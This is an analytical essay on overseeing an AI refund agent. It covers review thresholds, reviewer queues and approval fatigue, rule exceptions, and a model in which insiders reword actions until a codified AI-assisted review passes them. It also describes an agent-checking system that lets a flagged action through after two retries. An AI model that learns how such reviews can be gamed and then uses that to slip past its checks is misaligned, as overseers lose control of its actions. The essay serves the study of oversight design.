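A shop that uses the clustering test Tuttle applied to crack cocaine cases has to allow for prices, since many products cost $499. It should repeat the test whenever it moves the limit. If it lowers the limit to $200 and the cluster moves to $195, prices are an unlikely explanation.

*Discretion at the Margin* (2026) applies the test to public contracts in Colombia, comparing each contract's estimated value with the thresholds that applied to that public body that year. Of the contracts valued within 5% below the small-purchase threshold, 86% were in excess of the number a smooth pattern would predict. The figure was 63% at a higher threshold, for tenders. The law allows contracts exactly at the limit, but excluding them lowered the figures only to 82% and 59%.

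People can also split a payment. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a cardholder under Department of Veterans Affairs rules who bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then 16 more from the same vendor 22 minutes later. It also reports that a Commerce Department manager told five employees to split payments on phone bills. A clustering test could miss both cases if the separate payments were well below the limit, so the shop should also add up the refunds on each order.

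The manager also decides how strictly the software enforces the limit. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, software flagged doubtful prescriptions at one of three levels. It stopped 96.9% of those at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. The levels covered different kinds of problem, which may explain part of the gap. Still, downgrading a rule from a warning to a reminder may almost switch it off, even though the rule stays in the policy.

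### The queue

At first the shop refers 3% of its requests to staff:

10,000 × 3% = 300 cases; 300 × 5 minutes = 25 hours a month

After some bad publicity about fraud, the manager lowers the limit, and the software refers 12%:

10,000 × 12% = 1,200 cases; 25 hours ÷ 1,200 = 75 seconds per case

The tighter limit sends four times as many refunds to a person. To keep spending five minutes on each, the shop would need 100 hours of staff time. If it doesn't add staff time, each refund will get a quarter of the attention. Approval fatigue, which Anthropic's testers seemed to show, could make the reviews even worse.

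The shop can test this by planting requests that a careful reviewer would refuse. If reviewers catch as many in 75 seconds as they did in five minutes, the worry about the queue is wrong.

Reviewers' override rates are hard to compare because reviewers may see different cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Emergency staff overrode it 4% of the time, family and internal medicine doctors 52%, and rheumatologists 57%. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before and only about 4% of the rest, so rheumatologists' high rate may reflect seeing more patients who already take them rather than a tendency to ignore warnings.

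*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* likewise warns that an override may be justified, and advises managers not to rely on a single override rate. The shop should assign cases to reviewers at random, so that each gets a similar mix. Even then, if two reviewers each handle 150 cases and refuse about 20%, a difference of up to nine percentage points in their refusal rates could be chance.

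### Exceptions and imprecise rules

Suppose the shop lets its best customers skip the $500 limit over Christmas, and nobody removes the exception in January. Programmers make similar exceptions when they tell a code-checking tool to stop showing a certain warning. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) found that only a minor share of these suppressions were for false alarms. A significant number added technical debt, or shortcuts that need fixing later. The shop should therefore not assume that a growing list of exceptions just corrects bad rules.

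An exception can also be built into the software. In *Think Before You Act*, the software sends a flagged action back to the agent at most twice, then lets the next attempt through unchecked. This limit keeps the agent from getting stuck, but whoever set it also decided how many times an agent must try to get past the check.

The shop should audit each rule separately, because an average can hide a bad one. Reddy and colleagues found one gate that was right every time and another that was right in 5% of cases. The software in *Think Before You Act* uses a language model to turn a policy into yes/no questions about each action. The researchers dropped 17 of the 86 airline questions that signalled a violation too often in trials. This filter did not account for whether the agent had really broken the rule, so it could also remove a good question about a common violation. They had a better reason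 to switch off another airline check, because it had flagged 26% of the transfers to a human in conversations that otherwise succeeded.

Imprecise rules waste people's time on false alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose doctors got an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which later proved insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system, and a more selective version cut the number of alerts by 75%. But deciding which alerts to remove also takes judgment, and *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* notes that doctors may disagree about which ones are safe to remove. A shop that uses rules to screen refunds should also check a sample of those the rules let through, because a rule that stops very few refunds can look precise and still miss most fraud.

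### When people learn the rules

A rule layer that does well on all these tests at launch may weaken as people learn how it works. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this for governments. In the model, one government builds AI-assisted procedures in good faith, and a later government inherits them and wants to loosen the limits on its own power.

In the model, review either passes or flags each proposed action. The more an agency codifies its review, by standardising and recording it, the more consistent the results become. Consistency makes open violations easier to detect, but it also lets an insider reword a proposed action until it passes, then reuse whatever worked. The version that passes may look lawful and still do what the rules were supposed to prevent.

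Peterson combines the two kinds of abuse in one formula:

total risk = 1 − (1 − A) × e^−(B + k × scale × codification)

A is the chance that open abuse succeeds, which falls as codification rises. B covers hidden abuse that would be possible without any standard procedure. The scale is how much of the government's work goes through the system, and k is larger when safeguards are weak.

Peterson has no data, so the figures below use invented values. They assume that open abuse succeeds 50% of the time with no codification and 2.5% of the time with full codification, that B is zero, and that k × scale is 0.3 for the small system and 1 for the large one.

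| Codification | Total risk, small system | Total risk, large system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 29% | 41% |
| Half | 24% | 46% |
| Full | 28% | 64% |

Early codification helps in both systems because it stops the obvious abuses. Later steps prevent fewer abuses and keep making the review easier to learn. Full codification is much safer than none in the small system, but less safe than none in the large one.

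The reversal depends on codification both giving overseers better records and standardising decisions in a way insiders can learn from. When Peterson separates these effects, better records always reduce risk, and only the standardisation increases it. The reversal can also disappear if codification quickly reduces the number of arguable cases. In the shop, a $500 limit leaves much less to argue about than the word "damaged" does.

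Suppose a new manager at the shop earns a bonus for paying out less. She learns that auditors accept any refusal that has a reason code and an unanswered request for evidence. She has the agent keep asking for another photo until customers give up, and every refusal passes the audit.

Peterson suggests limiting how many versions an insider can try, separating the people who review actions from those who carry them out, and reversing bad decisions quickly. The first two would stop the manager from repeatedly testing refusals against the audit and then putting the successful ones into service herself. The drawback is that honest staff also learn from feedback, and limiting attempts would give them less of it.

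The argument is plausible but untested. Peterson predicts that, after a change of government, actions that pass review despite public objections will be more common where AI procedures are broad and standardised. The effect should be weaker where AI only advises or where few insiders see the results of reviews.

### Can responsibility always be divided?

Even if everyone is honest, the shop may struggle to say who is responsible for a wrong refund. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that above a certain level of AI autonomy, no legitimate division of responsibility exists. They set four conditions:

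- Only those who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI systems respond to each other. Suppose the refund agent passes requests to a fraud-checking agent, which advises a member of staff, whose answers change what the refund agent does next. This loop has three members. For each AI agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest product in the loop is its autonomy. They argue that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − autonomy, so:

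total responsibility ≤ number of members × (1 − autonomy)

If autonomy is 0.7, the three members can bear at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the responsibility, leaving at least 0.1 that nobody bears. The conditions cannot be met once autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. For a loop of two, the threshold is 0.5. The theorem does not cover one-way review, so it would not apply if staff decided each case and the agents did not adapt to their answers.

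The proof has a serious gap. It relies on members knowing little about each other's choices, but people can foresee a common outcome without knowing how it comes about. If the loop wrongly refuses 60% of honest customers every month, anyone who reads the monthly figures can expect it to happen again. One of the bounds in the paper's appendix accounts for how common the outcome is, but the theorem does not. At full autonomy, the theorem implies that every member assigns zero probability to something that actually happens.

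Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, but they assume that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100%, which low autonomy alone does not guarantee. They acknowledge that their simulations of 3,000 invented systems only check that the formula behaves as expected.

The conditions are questionable too. Under them, a driver who knowingly takes a 10% risk of killing someone could bear at most 10% of the responsibility for the death. Courts can also hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm, so legal shares need not add up to 100%. The theorem applies only to outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. The manager who set the limit and connected the two agents is outside the loop, but her choices affect refunds, and a customer's lawyer would probably question her first.

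The theorem therefore does not show that accountability is impossible for autonomous agents. Its distinction between one-way review and loops is still useful, because working out who decided what is easier when the agents do not adapt to a reviewer mid-case.

### Remedies and their costs

The shop could start by naming an owner for each category. The owner of "verified" would define what evidence counts, approve changes and answer for the results of the sample checks. Without owners, the shop could build up what Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, call "rule debt". Staff write business rules into an agent's instructions with no owner, version history or tests, and the organisation eventually has to find them all and reconcile them with its official policy. The paper does not measure how large this burden gets.

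Owners need time and some technical knowledge. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials, who said that compliance teams usually got involved only at set moments, such as the start of a project. These teams could veto a project, and some staff scaled back their plans before showing them to the teams. The researchers want the departments that use an agent to take on more of its oversight, but the officials described colleagues there as overworked and short of digital skills. The six officials came from one training course and cannot represent the German public sector, but a support manager at the shop would probably also lack the time and skills.

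When someone decides that a rule does not apply, for example because a store credit is not a refund, the shop should also log the decision with a name, a date and a reason. This takes a few minutes and avoids the situation in New York, where outsiders cannot tell whether a company considered the hiring-audit law. But the log is of little use unless somebody reads it, and the stated reason may not be the real one.

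Exceptions should expire unless somebody renews them. If the shop has 40 three-month exceptions and each renewal takes 15 minutes, renewing them all takes ten hours a quarter. People can start renewing exceptions out of habit, so they should have to see how much money went through each one before they renew it.

Appeals take more time. If 2% of customers appeal and each appeal takes 15 minutes, that is 50 hours a month, twice what the shop originally spent on its queue. Appeals also reveal only some mistakes, since a customer who gets too much money is unlikely to complain. An organisation can also correct the cases of people who object and keep applying the faulty rule to everyone else, as happened with Robodebt. Appeals staff therefore need a way to make the rule's owner respond when the same error recurs.

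American administrative law offers some limits on what people should delegate. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that Congress often gives power to agencies that know more than it does. Congress must give them an "intelligible principle" to guide them and be very explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. Agencies must consult the public on new rules and give their true reasons for a decision. A court can check whether an agency considered the evidence, even if the judges could not have made the decision themselves.

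Caputo applies this to the thresholds at which AI companies run full safety evaluations. Given clear guidance, an AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. He calls the analysis preliminary and notes that the Supreme Court is reconsidering parts of the doctrine. Consultation and written reasons also slow decisions, which matters if fraudsters change their methods every week.

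The shop could use a lighter version where the agent proposes a new limit from the refund data, support staff comment on it, and the manager decides and writes down why. She could end up accepting every proposal without much thought, like a reviewer with 75 seconds per case. To check for this, the shop could sometimes ask her to choose a limit before she sees the agent's figure.
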